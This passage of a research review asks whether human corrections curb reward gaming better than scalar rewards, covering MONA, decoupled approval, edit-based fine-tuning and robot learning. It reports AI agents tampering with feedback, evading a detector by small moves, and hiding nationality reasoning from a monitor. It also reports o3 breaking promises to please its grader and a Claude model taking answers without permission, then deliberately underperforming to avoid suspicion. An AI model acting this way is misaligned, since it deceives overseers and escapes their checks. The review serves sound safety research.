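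When a supervisor makes no correction, the record also doesn't show whether they checked carefully and found nothing wrong or had stopped watching. With ratings, a designer can see which runs the rater has judged.

Even a perfectly attentive corrector gives biased feedback when some errors are hidden from view. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors a day, 80 of which the corrector can see, and each round of training removes half of the visible ones. After three rounds, 10 visible errors remain, along with all 20 hidden ones. The corrector has seen errors fall by 87.5 per cent, but the total has fallen by only 70 per cent, and two-thirds of the remaining errors are hidden. This example assumes the number of hidden errors stays roughly constant, as it would if the learner ignores the absence of correction, but a learner that treats it as approval may make more of them.

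*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that people who supervise AI agents get worse at it. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. The more reliable a system becomes, the less its supervisors practise the skills they need when it fails, which Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. If developers train on approvals given with little attention, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make supervision even worse. Mitchell and colleagues propose this loop as a danger but do not test it.

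One proposed remedy is to plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether the corrector catches them. This would give a designer some idea of how much to trust the work when the corrector doesn't object, at least for errors like the planted ones.

What an agent displays can also change how much feedback it gets. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues (2013) had 51 people train TAMER agents. Some saw a display of the agent's uncertainty, and others saw its performance. Both displays led people to train for longer and give more feedback, but only the performance display made the agents better at the task. The researchers suggest that people concentrated on whatever the display measured. The researchers designed the displays, so the agents were not manipulating anyone. But an agent that controlled its own display, and that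 benefited from getting less feedback, could use the display to discourage correction.

### Influencing the objective itself

An agent that infers an objective from people can have a reason to influence what it infers. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn their objective while pursuing it. Their example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends, where banking is easier to succeed in than medicine. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this process riggable because the learner's actions change which objective it can expect to end up with. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking only reveals a fact that the child cannot change.

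They turned the example into a small grid world. Money lies one step north of the agent and is worth 10 under the banker objective. A stethoscope lies one step south and is worth 1 under the doctor objective. The father stands one step west, and every step costs 0.1. Until the agent asks a parent, its reward is the average of the two objectives. In one version, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent can learn this by experience. Its options are:

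- Ask the father, come back and fetch the stethoscope: 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.
- Ask nobody and take the money: 10/2 − 0.1 = 4.9.

The agent learned not to ask, and it earned −0.1 under the doctor objective, which either parent would have confirmed. An agent that can predict an unwelcome correction may likewise do best by its own standards if it avoids the corrector.

An agent that cannot shift the odds can still manipulate its rewards. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that plays White or Black depending on a coin toss and gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded when its side loses. Each objective still has a 50 per cent chance of being selected, so the process is not riggable. The program will swap the rewards anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

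Their remedy is to define the objective by what the person would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy, such as going straight to the mother. In the grid world, this agent goes directly to the stethoscope and earns 0.9, since avoiding the mother no longer changes the objective. In a realistic setting, the agent would need to work out reliably what someone would have said, and the designers would have to define "mother" and "asking" in terms a program can use.

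Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent runs. Human correction is such a process. The danger applies to learners that consider their own future learning when they choose actions. Losey and colleagues' robot avoids this danger because it plans as if nobody will push it again, and an imitator avoids it because it is trained only to fit a record that is already complete.

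### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, let the agent maximise a person's approval but separate each action from the feedback on it. At every step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the person about the other. It then learns only from the answer:

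θ ← θ + α × d × ∇ log π(s, k).

Here k is the action the agent asked about, and d is the approval it received, including any distortion caused by the action it carried out. The discount factor is 0, so the person must consider long-term consequences when judging an action.

Suppose an agent can either work, which a person rates at 1, or tamper with the feedback, which the person rates at 0 but which adds 10 to the next score the agent receives. It currently does each half the time. If it gets feedback on the action it takes, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, the agent asks about an action chosen independently of the one it takes, so half of its questions about either action coincide with tampering. Questions about working therefore score 1 + 5 = 6 on average, and questions about tampering score 0 + 5 = 5. Because tampering raises both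 averages equally, the agent learns to work.

The guarantee has two conditions. First, the person's approval must be accurate, so decoupling doesn't help when someone thinks the hovering hand is holding the object. Second, the distortion must add the same amount to the score for every question. A chatbot that put its user in a generous mood would roughly meet this condition, but one that convinced the user of a particular wrong answer would not, because only that answer's rating would rise. Uesato and colleagues consider the second condition too strict for many real situations, but suspect that decoupling can help even when the condition isn't strictly met.

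The experiment used a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The feedback was represented by the distance between two blocks, which an agent could change by moving them. A program supplied the approval and was not designed to punish tampering. An episode counted as tampering if the recorded feedback differed from the true feedback by more than a set threshold.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
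|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Myopic approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with feedback the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

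Myopia alone removed most of the tampering. The myopic agents moved the blocks only when they came across them on the way to apples. Decoupling removed much of the rest. The 6 per cent in the last row comes from an agent that gained nothing by tampering, so some disturbance of the blocks is probably accidental.

The detector ended 98 per cent of episodes when Uesato and colleagues tested it on a tampering agent that had not trained against it. An agent trained against the detector learned to shift each block a little at a time, and tampered without being stopped in 46 per cent of episodes.

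Decoupled approval is harder for the person giving it than ordinary feedback, because they have to imagine the result of an action that never happened. It also took far more feedback than people could give, since the agents trained for around 100 million steps.

Uesato and colleagues tested DAgger in the same world. When the agent could not alter the labels, it tampered in 8 per cent of episodes and earned 14.0. When the labels also passed through the movable blocks, it did much worse, which they attribute mainly to how the blocks stored the labels. They leave open what happens when an imitator's actions can influence the person demonstrating.

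## Do written corrections and approval of single steps protect language models?

Uesato and colleagues used myopic approval to train agents that collected apples in a simulated world. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, to language models. Training credits each step only with its own reward, and the overseer thinks ahead when setting that reward. With written corrections, a person instead comments on a model's answer or rewrites it, and training turns the result into an example to copy, a comparison or a score.

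### How MONA assigns credit

Some reward hacks take a single step, such as a flattering reply that earns a good rating. Others need at least two steps that work only in combination. MONA targets only these multi-step hacks, which are harder to catch because the early steps can look harmless or undermine the evaluation of later ones.

In place of the return, a MONA agent in state s picks the action a that maximises

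r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

Here r_I is the step's immediate reward, and r_A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Later rewards do not count, as with TAMER's myopic choice. The designer applies this to a language model by splitting each recorded run into single steps and training the model on each step's own reward.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present state, its reward and its approval. A MONA agent therefore gains nothing by setting up a trick for later. Like other myopic learners, it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step.

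### Easy tests, slanted summaries and a blocked camera

In the first of three test environments, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution and then wrote the solution. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for whether they covered the whole problem. The solution's score was the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Gemini was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training.

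Suppose that writing correct tests earns 0.1 and the program then earns the fraction of tests it passes. A model that writes ten thorough tests and passes seven gets 0.8, while one that writes the same trivial test ten times and passes them all gets 1.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with the whole total, so it favors trivial tests. MONA credits that step with 0.1 in both cases, so it favors neither kind of test.

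After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing tests of this kind. For a list-sorting problem, it repeated one test ten times with an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent earned more measured reward, but the MONA agent's programs did better on thorough tests that neither agent had seen.

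The second environment tested whether a model would hide its reasoning from a monitor. Gemini summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues rigged the data so that the "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. The applicant's finances pointed to the same decision only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. Each correct decision earned 1 and each wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

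The MONA agent reached roughly that limit, and the ordinary agent exceeded it while the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The ordinary agent had learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English, and to use that tone when making its decision. When Farquhar and colleagues swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not. A person checking the summaries one at a time would have had little to correct.

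The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. Each box earns a reward of 1, so an agent can double its reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. A program calculated the approval from the value of doing the task properly. The fully myopic agent never learned to block the camera, but agents that planned further ahead did. An agent that started out blocking the camera every time also stopped doing so when trained with MONA, so MONA can remove this behavior as well as prevent it.

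Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the published results for a neural-network version of this task. In the released data, the ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5 per cent of cases, while the MONA agent never did and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. This check confirms the original figures but does not independently replicate the training.

In another environment, a series of auctions, Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude and MONA to prevent it. Under ordinary training, the bidders tried several ways of colluding but never settled on one, so the experiment could not test whether MONA prevents collusion.

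### Approval that waits for the outcome

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer arrives at the approval. Farquhar and colleagues rank the options roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer asks whether the step would help if they had to finish the task themselves.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on.
3. The overseer delegates that prediction to someone better informed, such as a research team or a prediction market.
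4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and looks at the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality, and the overseer approves steps according to the final reward.

The last option is ordinary reinforcement learning under another name. Even the third option can fail, because traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and predict a high reward, which would raise the approval for cheating.

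A loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues showed the danger of basing approval on outcomes. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the reward for the copy's decision as the approval. The trained agent no longer gained by coordinating with its future self, so it learned to manipulate the frozen copy instead, again by slanting the summaries. An overseer who waits to see how a step turns out can make the same mistake by approving steps whose success they cannot explain.

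Overseers will also be less accurate than the program in Camera Dropbox. Heath replaced the program's exact approval with small models trained to predict intended and hacked behaviour. The best run with a calibrated model showed no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath warns that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. These runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training could bring back either the skill or the hacking.

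### What a short-sighted model can still do, and what it cannot

MONA does not stop a model from cheating within one step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately. That limit is easy to state for a line of dialogue but much harder for a long program written in one go. MONA would not have helped the misled evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments, because they were judging single answers.

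MONA also does not guarantee that a model will avoid multi-step hacks. An action that scores well on its own may happen to set up such a hack, which the model can then exploit one step at a time. A model may also have learned goals elsewhere in training that give it other reasons to cheat.

Approving single steps can limit performance. In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer scoring each move would probably have marked it down, and a program trained with MONA would not have learned it. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that training on step scores is certain to preserve the best final outcome only if every action that maximises the total step score also leads to that outcome. A score based only on the latest exchange can fail this test because it ignores earlier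 evidence.

Even so, a MONA agent can do better than its overseer. Suppose an expert's usual move leads to a result worth 5, but another move, followed by the expert's normal play, would lead to 7. An imitator copies the usual move, while a MONA agent picks the better one if the approval reflects these values. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent does at least as well as the expert when approval is accurate in this way, even though neither plans beyond what the expert could carry out.

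In 2025 they advised against using MONA for the models of the time, because developers could still detect most hacking and correct the reward. They expected that to change as models became more capable, and warned that training against a weak monitor can teach a model to evade it.

### From a comment to a training example

Approval of a step is still a number, without the reason behind it. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, introduced a way to train on a written comment instead:

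1. The model writes an answer, such as a summary of a Reddit post.
2. A person describes its most important shortcoming.
3. A model uses the comment to write five revisions.
4. A model estimates how well each revision follows the comment, and the program keeps the best one.
5. Training makes the original model more likely to produce that revision from the post alone, without the comment.

The method depends on the model understanding the comment. In a preliminary test, models had to remove specified offensive words from a sentence and change nothing else. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did this without error 38.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.2 per cent for the next largest. Scheurer and colleagues found that, for the largest models, training on revised summaries worked at least as well as training on summaries that people had written from scratch.

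The check in step 4 was weak. Human evaluators preferred the revision it chose to a random one 56 per cent of the time, but they preferred the longest revision 65 per cent of the time. If evaluators favour length this much, a model that maximises their approval could learn to pad its summaries. The imitation method is less exposed to this problem because it trains only on revisions prompted by someone's comment, but a bias in the check still affects which revisions the model copies.

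Newer methods change how the model learns from the revision. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) trains a model to produce on its first attempt what it would have written after a critique, and weights each revision by an estimate of its reward. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses feedback such as error messages from a program. The model reads the message, predicts word by word what it should have written, and then learns to make those predictions without the message. This needs no separate reward model, but the feedback can still lead to a bad revision. If the model is told only that a certain test failed, it might revise the program to handle that test as a special case.

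In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people highlighted phrases they disliked and gave reasons, and a small model with eight billion parameters rewrote the phrases one at a time. Giving this feedback took people only 9 per cent longer than choosing the better of two answers. The ratings below come from human judges who compared the trained models and, as in chess, a higher rating means more wins.

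| Training | Rating from human judges |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 1383 |
| Imitating the final rewrites | 1377 |
| Learning from ordinary comparisons of two answers | 1465 |
| Learning to prefer the final rewrite to the original | 1612 |
| Learning to prefer each rewrite to the version before it | 1634 |

Training the model to imitate the rewrites did not help, but training it to prefer them to the originals helped a great deal. The last two methods started from the model already trained to imitate the rewrites, so the gain came from comparing the rewrites with the originals, as it did for Jiang and colleagues' robots. However, the judges' ratings measure what people liked, and CH-Wang and colleagues did not test whether the preferred answers were more accurate.

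### One edit, three lessons

Whether an edit protects against gaming depends on what training does with it. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe three ways to use the same record of a request x, a model's draft y and the user's edited version y′:

- **Imitation.** Training raises the probability of y′ given x.
- **Preference.** Training raises the probability of y′ relative to y.
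- **Cost.** A program counts how much the user changed, a second model learns to predict this number, and reinforcement learning minimises the prediction.

Suppose an assistant drafts two emails. The first has the right meeting date but a stiff greeting, and the user changes 12 words. The second reads smoothly but has the wrong date, and the user sends it without noticing.

| Method | Lesson from the stiff email | Lesson from the email with the wrong date |
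|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Write the corrected email | Write the email with the wrong date |
| Preference | Prefer the corrected email to the draft | None, because the two versions are identical |
| Cost | Avoid such drafts (cost 12) | Write more such drafts (cost 0) |

All three methods miss the wrong date, but only minimising edits makes the wrong email score better than the honest one. A model that minimises edits benefits from anything that discourages editing, so it could write text that looks finished or put a doubtful claim where the user is unlikely to check it. A model that learns by imitation may repeat the error, but it gains nothing by making errors harder to find.

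The preference method lies between the two. Like imitation, it learns from a fixed record, but the model can still exaggerate whatever distinguishes edited text from drafts. If users usually lengthen drafts, for example, the model may write longer text than any user wanted.

Misra and colleagues found that a combination of methods worked better than any single one on two writing tasks with simulated users. They trained several models in advance and picked among them according to how much users edited their answers. This makes the edit count the basis for selection again, but only among a few finished models. Their mathematical guarantees also assume that users always have some chance of turning a draft into the best possible answer, which is false when a draft contains an error that users never see.

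### When words teach exponentially faster than a score

A comment can also reduce the trial and error a learner needs. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, analyse a learner that receives comments but never sees its reward. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses about the task and rules out those that conflict with the comments. The difficulty of a task depends on what they call its transfer eluder dimension, the number of attempts in a row that can each still reveal something new about the reward.

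The main example is a solution with L steps, where each step has |S| options and only one sequence is correct. The table shows how the difficulty grows. Its figures assume five steps with ten options each and ignore constant factors.

| Feedback | Growth | Five steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | \|S\|ᴸ | 100,000 |
| Where the first mistake is | \|S\| × L | 50 |
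| How to correct the first mistake | L | 5 |
| The full correct solution | constant | 1 |

A learner told only that its answer is wrong may have to try nearly every sequence of steps. If it is told that step 3 is wrong, it can keep the first two steps and try other options for the third. If it is also given the right third step, it doesn't need to search. The gain over reward alone is exponential because each extra step multiplies the number of possible solutions but adds only one correction.

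The gap is this large because the reward is all or nothing. If the score counted the correct steps, the learner could change one step at a time and would need only about 50 attempts. For a task like this, a better score could provide much of the benefit of being told where the mistake is, but only a correction also gives the learner the right step, so it doesn't have to search for it.

Xu and colleagues prove more generally that learning from comments is no harder than learning from reward, provided the comments reveal at least as much about the reward as observing it would. They also assume that the learner can interpret the comments, that one of its hypotheses is true, and that this hypothesis fits the feedback at least as well on average as any other. A critic who is consistently fooled violates the last assumption. The learner then reaches the wrong conclusion, and more detailed comments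 may only make it do so sooner. The theory explains why corrections teach quickly, but it doesn't show that they resist gaming.

### What a single number may discard

Parris (2026), in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity*, suggests that scores may cause some failures by mixing different kinds of dissatisfaction. A person may mark an answer down because it is false, slow, badly formatted or open about its uncertainty. If training combines these complaints into one number, the model receives a lower score without the reason for it. Parris calls this semantic reward collapse.

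Suppose a rater scores answers for accuracy and smoothness, and training adds the two scores. An honest "I don't know" gets 0 for accuracy and −0.8 for smoothness, for a total of −0.8. A fluent guess gets 0.5 for smoothness, plus 1 for accuracy if it is right or −1 if it is wrong. If guesses are right 40 per cent of the time, they average −0.2 for accuracy and 0.3 in total, so the model learns to guess. The separate scores would have shown that guessing lowered the average accuracy score.

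Counting edits can hide the reason for a correction in the same way. Fixing a wrong date may take one changed character, while fixing a stiff greeting takes a dozen words. A model that minimises the number of edits will therefore prioritise greetings over dates, even though the user may care far more about the date.

Parris proposes scoring accuracy, usefulness, format and openness about uncertainty separately, and not letting training sacrifice openness to improve the other scores. The hypothesis is untested. Parris predicts that models trained this way would judge their own confidence better without becoming much less useful, but acknowledges that false answers have many other causes and that a model rewarded for admitting uncertainty might hedge too much. Separate scores would still be proxies, and a model could learn to game each of them.

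### Models that work for the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents evidence that training on scores can change what a model pays attention to. It studies reward-seeking, the degree to which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs about the grader to tell them apart.

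The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, a grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while company leaders want honesty. In the other's, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders want the task finished at any cost. The researchers then gave both copies a task that required promising a supervisor not to use an editing tool that they needed to finish. A model that acts only on what its leaders want should keep the promise more often when they want honesty, whatever the grader rewards.

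They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning, all without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Both versions sided with the grader, but the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar change. In coding tasks, later versions were also more likely to adopt trivial habits, such as using a certain type of quotation mark, if they believed the grader preferred them. Their responses to conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. Højmark and colleagues examined other explanations, such as later versions remembering the documents better, and found that none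 accounted for the results.

Models that others had trained to hack rewards were also more sensitive to the grader. In one coding test, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

Reward-seeking makes it harder to tell what a successful correction has taught a model. A model corrected for lying may learn to value honesty, or it may learn that this grader checks for lies. The late version of o3 looked honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and a person who saw only those runs would have found little to correct. Højmark and colleagues also cite one of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models, which obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

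MONA would remove the incentive to prepare a deception over several steps, but it could still teach a model to guess what the overseer wants to see at each step. Training a model to imitate written edits avoids rewarding such guesses, but training it to minimise the number of edits does not.

A model trained by imitation can still seek reward, because it can copy the habit from its examples. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues used imitation to make a model that tried to please its grader, training it on examples of such behaviour. There is a hint of the same effect in the four pairs of models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared before and after reinforcement learning. Gaming increased least in the OLMo pair, whose starting model had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of two models trained by reinforcement learning. An editor who starts from such a model's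 drafts would have to notice and remove the habit, or the next model could learn it from the edited text.

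## Do corrections reduce gaming when compared directly with scalar reward?

Few experiments train one agent on corrections and another on scalar reward for the same task, then count how often each agent games it. Most comparisons measure how well or how quickly the agents learn. The best evidence on gaming comes from agents that were already exploiting a flawed reward when researchers added human feedback.

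### Repairing a reward that agents exploit

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's flawed reward and learn a correction to add to it:

repaired reward = hand-written reward + g(s, a, s′).

Here g is a neural network and s′ is the state that follows action a in state s. The method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), starts with g at zero and repeats four steps:

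1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Run it alongside a reference policy, which is a safe but possibly mediocre way of doing the task.
3. Ask which run is better, for many pairs with one run from each policy.
4. Adjust g until the repaired reward agrees with the answers.

Suppose that the CoastRunners boat scores 40 in the lagoon and 25 for finishing the race, and a person prefers the race. To match this preference, g can add more than 15 to the race's reward or subtract more than 15 from the lagoon's. Adding to the race's reward is risky, because it also rewards any mistakes the boat made in that run. PBRR therefore penalises changes to the reward of the preferred run, so that g mostly lowers the reward of the rejected one. It also penalises changes where the hand-written reward already ranked the two runs correctly. Both penalties fade over time, in case the hand-written reward has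 other kinds of error.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four simulated tasks with flawed rewards.

| Task | Flaw in the hand-written reward | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | To keep strict lockdowns even when infections were low |
| Giving insulin | Puts the cost of treatment first | To save money at the expense of the patient's health |
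| Controlling self-driving cars on a motorway | Pays for average speed | To block the slip road so that other cars could not join |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Counts tomatoes that look watered | To visit a sprinkler that made dry tomatoes look watered |

They compared it with five alternatives. One used the hand-written reward without feedback but kept the agent close to the reference policy. Two learned a whole new reward from preferences, and two repaired the hand-written reward in other ways. They measured return under the true reward, on a scale where the reference policy scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 1.

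After two rounds of feedback, PBRR did much better than every alternative on three tasks and about as well as learning a reward from scratch on the fourth, the motorway task. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks and beat the reference policy on each. These results are averages of three training runs. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed the two penalties on g, the repaired reward gave too much reward to the reference policy's poor actions, and the agents did worse on every task.

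This is evidence about gaming, because an agent that blocks the slip road earns a low true return however high its average speed. But the feedback consisted of preferences that a program generated from the true reward, and preferences do not show the agent what it should have done. The experiment therefore shows that correcting a flawed score can be better than discarding it, but not whether demonstrated fixes would work better than preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention earlier work that uses corrective actions for this purpose, but their own test environments do not supply them.

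The agent also still maximises a number. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained agents on the repaired reward for longer than usual, performance held up or improved in the pandemic and motorway tasks but eventually got worse in the insulin task, possibly because the repaired reward still contained something to exploit. They prove that, with unlimited and error-free preferences, PBRR ends with a policy at least as good as the reference policy. This guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor, and it doesn't apply if the agent can fool the person comparing the runs.

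### Six kinds of feedback for the same learner

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) included corrections in a broader comparison, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They worked in ten simulated environments, most of them involving walking robots or motorway driving. They took 50-step clips from agents at various stages of training and generated six types of feedback:

- **Ratings.** Each clip gets a score from 1 to 10, based on its true return.
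- **Comparisons.** The clip with the higher return wins.
- **Corrections.** An expert program starts from the same situation as the clip, and its attempt counts as a correction if it earns more.
- **Demonstrations.** The expert's attempts stand alone, without the clips they improve on.
- **Descriptions.** A group of similar situations and actions gets its average true reward.
- **Compared descriptions.** The group with the higher average reward wins.

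The study then trained a reward model on each type of feedback, and trained a new agent to maximise that model's predictions. It treated each correction as a comparison in which the expert's attempt ranked above the original clip. The study therefore tests how much information a correction contains, but not whether imitating it is safer than maximising a score.

Descriptions and compared descriptions generally produced the best agents, although a simulated swimmer learned best from demonstrations. But a description reports the average true reward for a class of behaviour, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that this would be hard to get from a person.

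In the tasks with simulated robot bodies, reward models trained on corrections or demonstrations matched the true reward less closely than the others. Metz and colleagues attribute this to the feedback coming from an expert's behaviour and not directly from the reward. However, a simulated humanoid performed almost as well as the experts with reward models that matched poorly, while a four-legged robot performed badly with models that matched well. The four-legged robot could have found the few behaviours its reward models overrated, or it could have had ordinary training difficulties, but Metz and colleagues did not check for exploits.

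Random errors in the feedback changed the ranking of the feedback types. Ratings and comparisons matched the true reward much less closely, while the match declined less for descriptions. Demonstrations also changed less, but they had matched less closely to begin with. Moderate errors sometimes improved the agents that learned from corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that the errors kept the reward model from giving too much weight to small differences between similar clips. Combining all six types matched the best single type in one running task but did no better than average in a walking task, so it was not a reliable remedy.

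An agent that games its corrector causes systematic errors, so robustness to random errors does not protect against it. For example, a person who sees the robotic claw from only one camera will overrate its performance in the same way every time.

### Robots that learn from both signals

HACO's car learned from human takeovers alone and matched the success rate of a car trained on a reward. Other robot systems combine takeovers with a reward. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, HIL-SERL, in which a robot earns a reward only when an image classifier judges that it has finished the task. A person watches the robot practise and takes over when it gets stuck. The robot learns from both its own actions and the person's through ordinary reinforcement learning, with a discount factor of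 about 0.97, so finishing sooner earns it a higher return.

Luo and colleagues tested what happens without corrections on three tasks. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Training | Inserting a memory card | Fitting a car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward and 200 demonstrations | 48 | 0 | 100 |
| Imitation, no reward | 29 | 41 | 46 |
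| HIL-SERL | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The imitators learned from corrections in the first two tasks but only from demonstrations in the pan task, where corrections are impractical. Corrections had the clearest effect in the dashboard task, where the robot always succeeded with 20 demonstrations and corrections but never with 200 demonstrations and no corrections. The reward is zero until every pin is in its hole, so a robot without help is unlikely to discover how to earn it.

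Corrections thus helped the robot earn the reward, and learning from the reward then made it perform better than imitation did. Across all tasks, HIL-SERL succeeded every time and took 5.4 seconds on average. Robots trained by imitation succeeded 49.7 per cent of the time and took 9.6 seconds, although in most tasks they received as many practice runs and a similar number of takeovers.

None of this shows that corrections reduce gaming. The robots without corrections failed because they could not find the reward, not because they gamed it. A robot could exploit HIL-SERL's proxy, a classifier that was wrong on up to 5 per cent of test images. Luo and colleagues sometimes collected extra examples to correct its mistakes. In one task, the computer also started up after the robot had assembled its motherboard, a check that did not depend on the classifier.

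Luo and colleagues also warn operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because the robot then overestimates how well it is doing, especially early in training. HACO's car had a similar problem: it learned to assign high value to the edge of the road because rescues began there. In the HIL-SERL tasks that Luo and colleagues tracked, takeovers fell to zero by the end of training, so the robots had not come to rely on rescue.

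Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a larger system from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Their method, RECAP, works as follows:

1. The robot attempts the task, and an expert may take over to correct it.
2. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A neural network learns from these labels to predict how many steps remain before success.
4. The program marks each action as positive if it improved the robot's prospects by more than a set amount, and as negative otherwise. It always marks the expert's corrections as positive.
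5. The robot's model learns to produce actions that fit either mark. In use, it receives the positive mark.

RECAP more than doubled successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model trained on demonstrations. Amin and colleagues did not measure how much of this improvement came from the corrections, but two of their laundry experiments used no corrections.

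In one experiment, the robot folded T-shirts and shorts. After two rounds of 300 attempts each, it completed 50 per cent more items per hour. In the other, the researchers laid out a shirt in a way that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down. They counted an attempt as a success only if the collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time. This required a person to notice the fault and tighten the definition of success, but not to show the robot a better way to fold.

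In the collar experiment, a stricter score removed a specific bad habit, which suggests that corrections are not the only way to do so, at least where a person can easily see whether the result is right. Amin and colleagues consider corrections useful for fixing large mistakes and helping the robot discover new behaviour. They doubt that corrections can do everything, because takeovers disrupt the robot, experts vary in quality, and subtle qualities such as overall speed are hard to correct.

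The learning algorithm also mattered. When Amin and colleagues gave the same laundry data to two other reinforcement learning methods, both completed far fewer items per hour than RECAP. The result of comparing corrections with scalar reward can therefore depend on how well each learner uses its signal. Newer robot studies still concentrate on skill. For example, *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares its method with HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger on five tasks by success, human intervention and efficiency.

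### The case for improving the reward

Leike and colleagues argue that designers can in principle solve reward gaming by improving the reward model. If an agent can behave acceptably at all, some reward function makes acceptable behaviour optimal. A trivial example rewards the agent every few steps, but only if everything it has done so far is acceptable. Learning such a function from a realistic amount of feedback is hard, however, and they call this possibly the greatest weakness of their approach.

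Skalse and colleagues' theorem does not rule out the approach, because training may never find the policies that a proxy ranks wrongly. Each improvement to the reward can make training less likely to find them.

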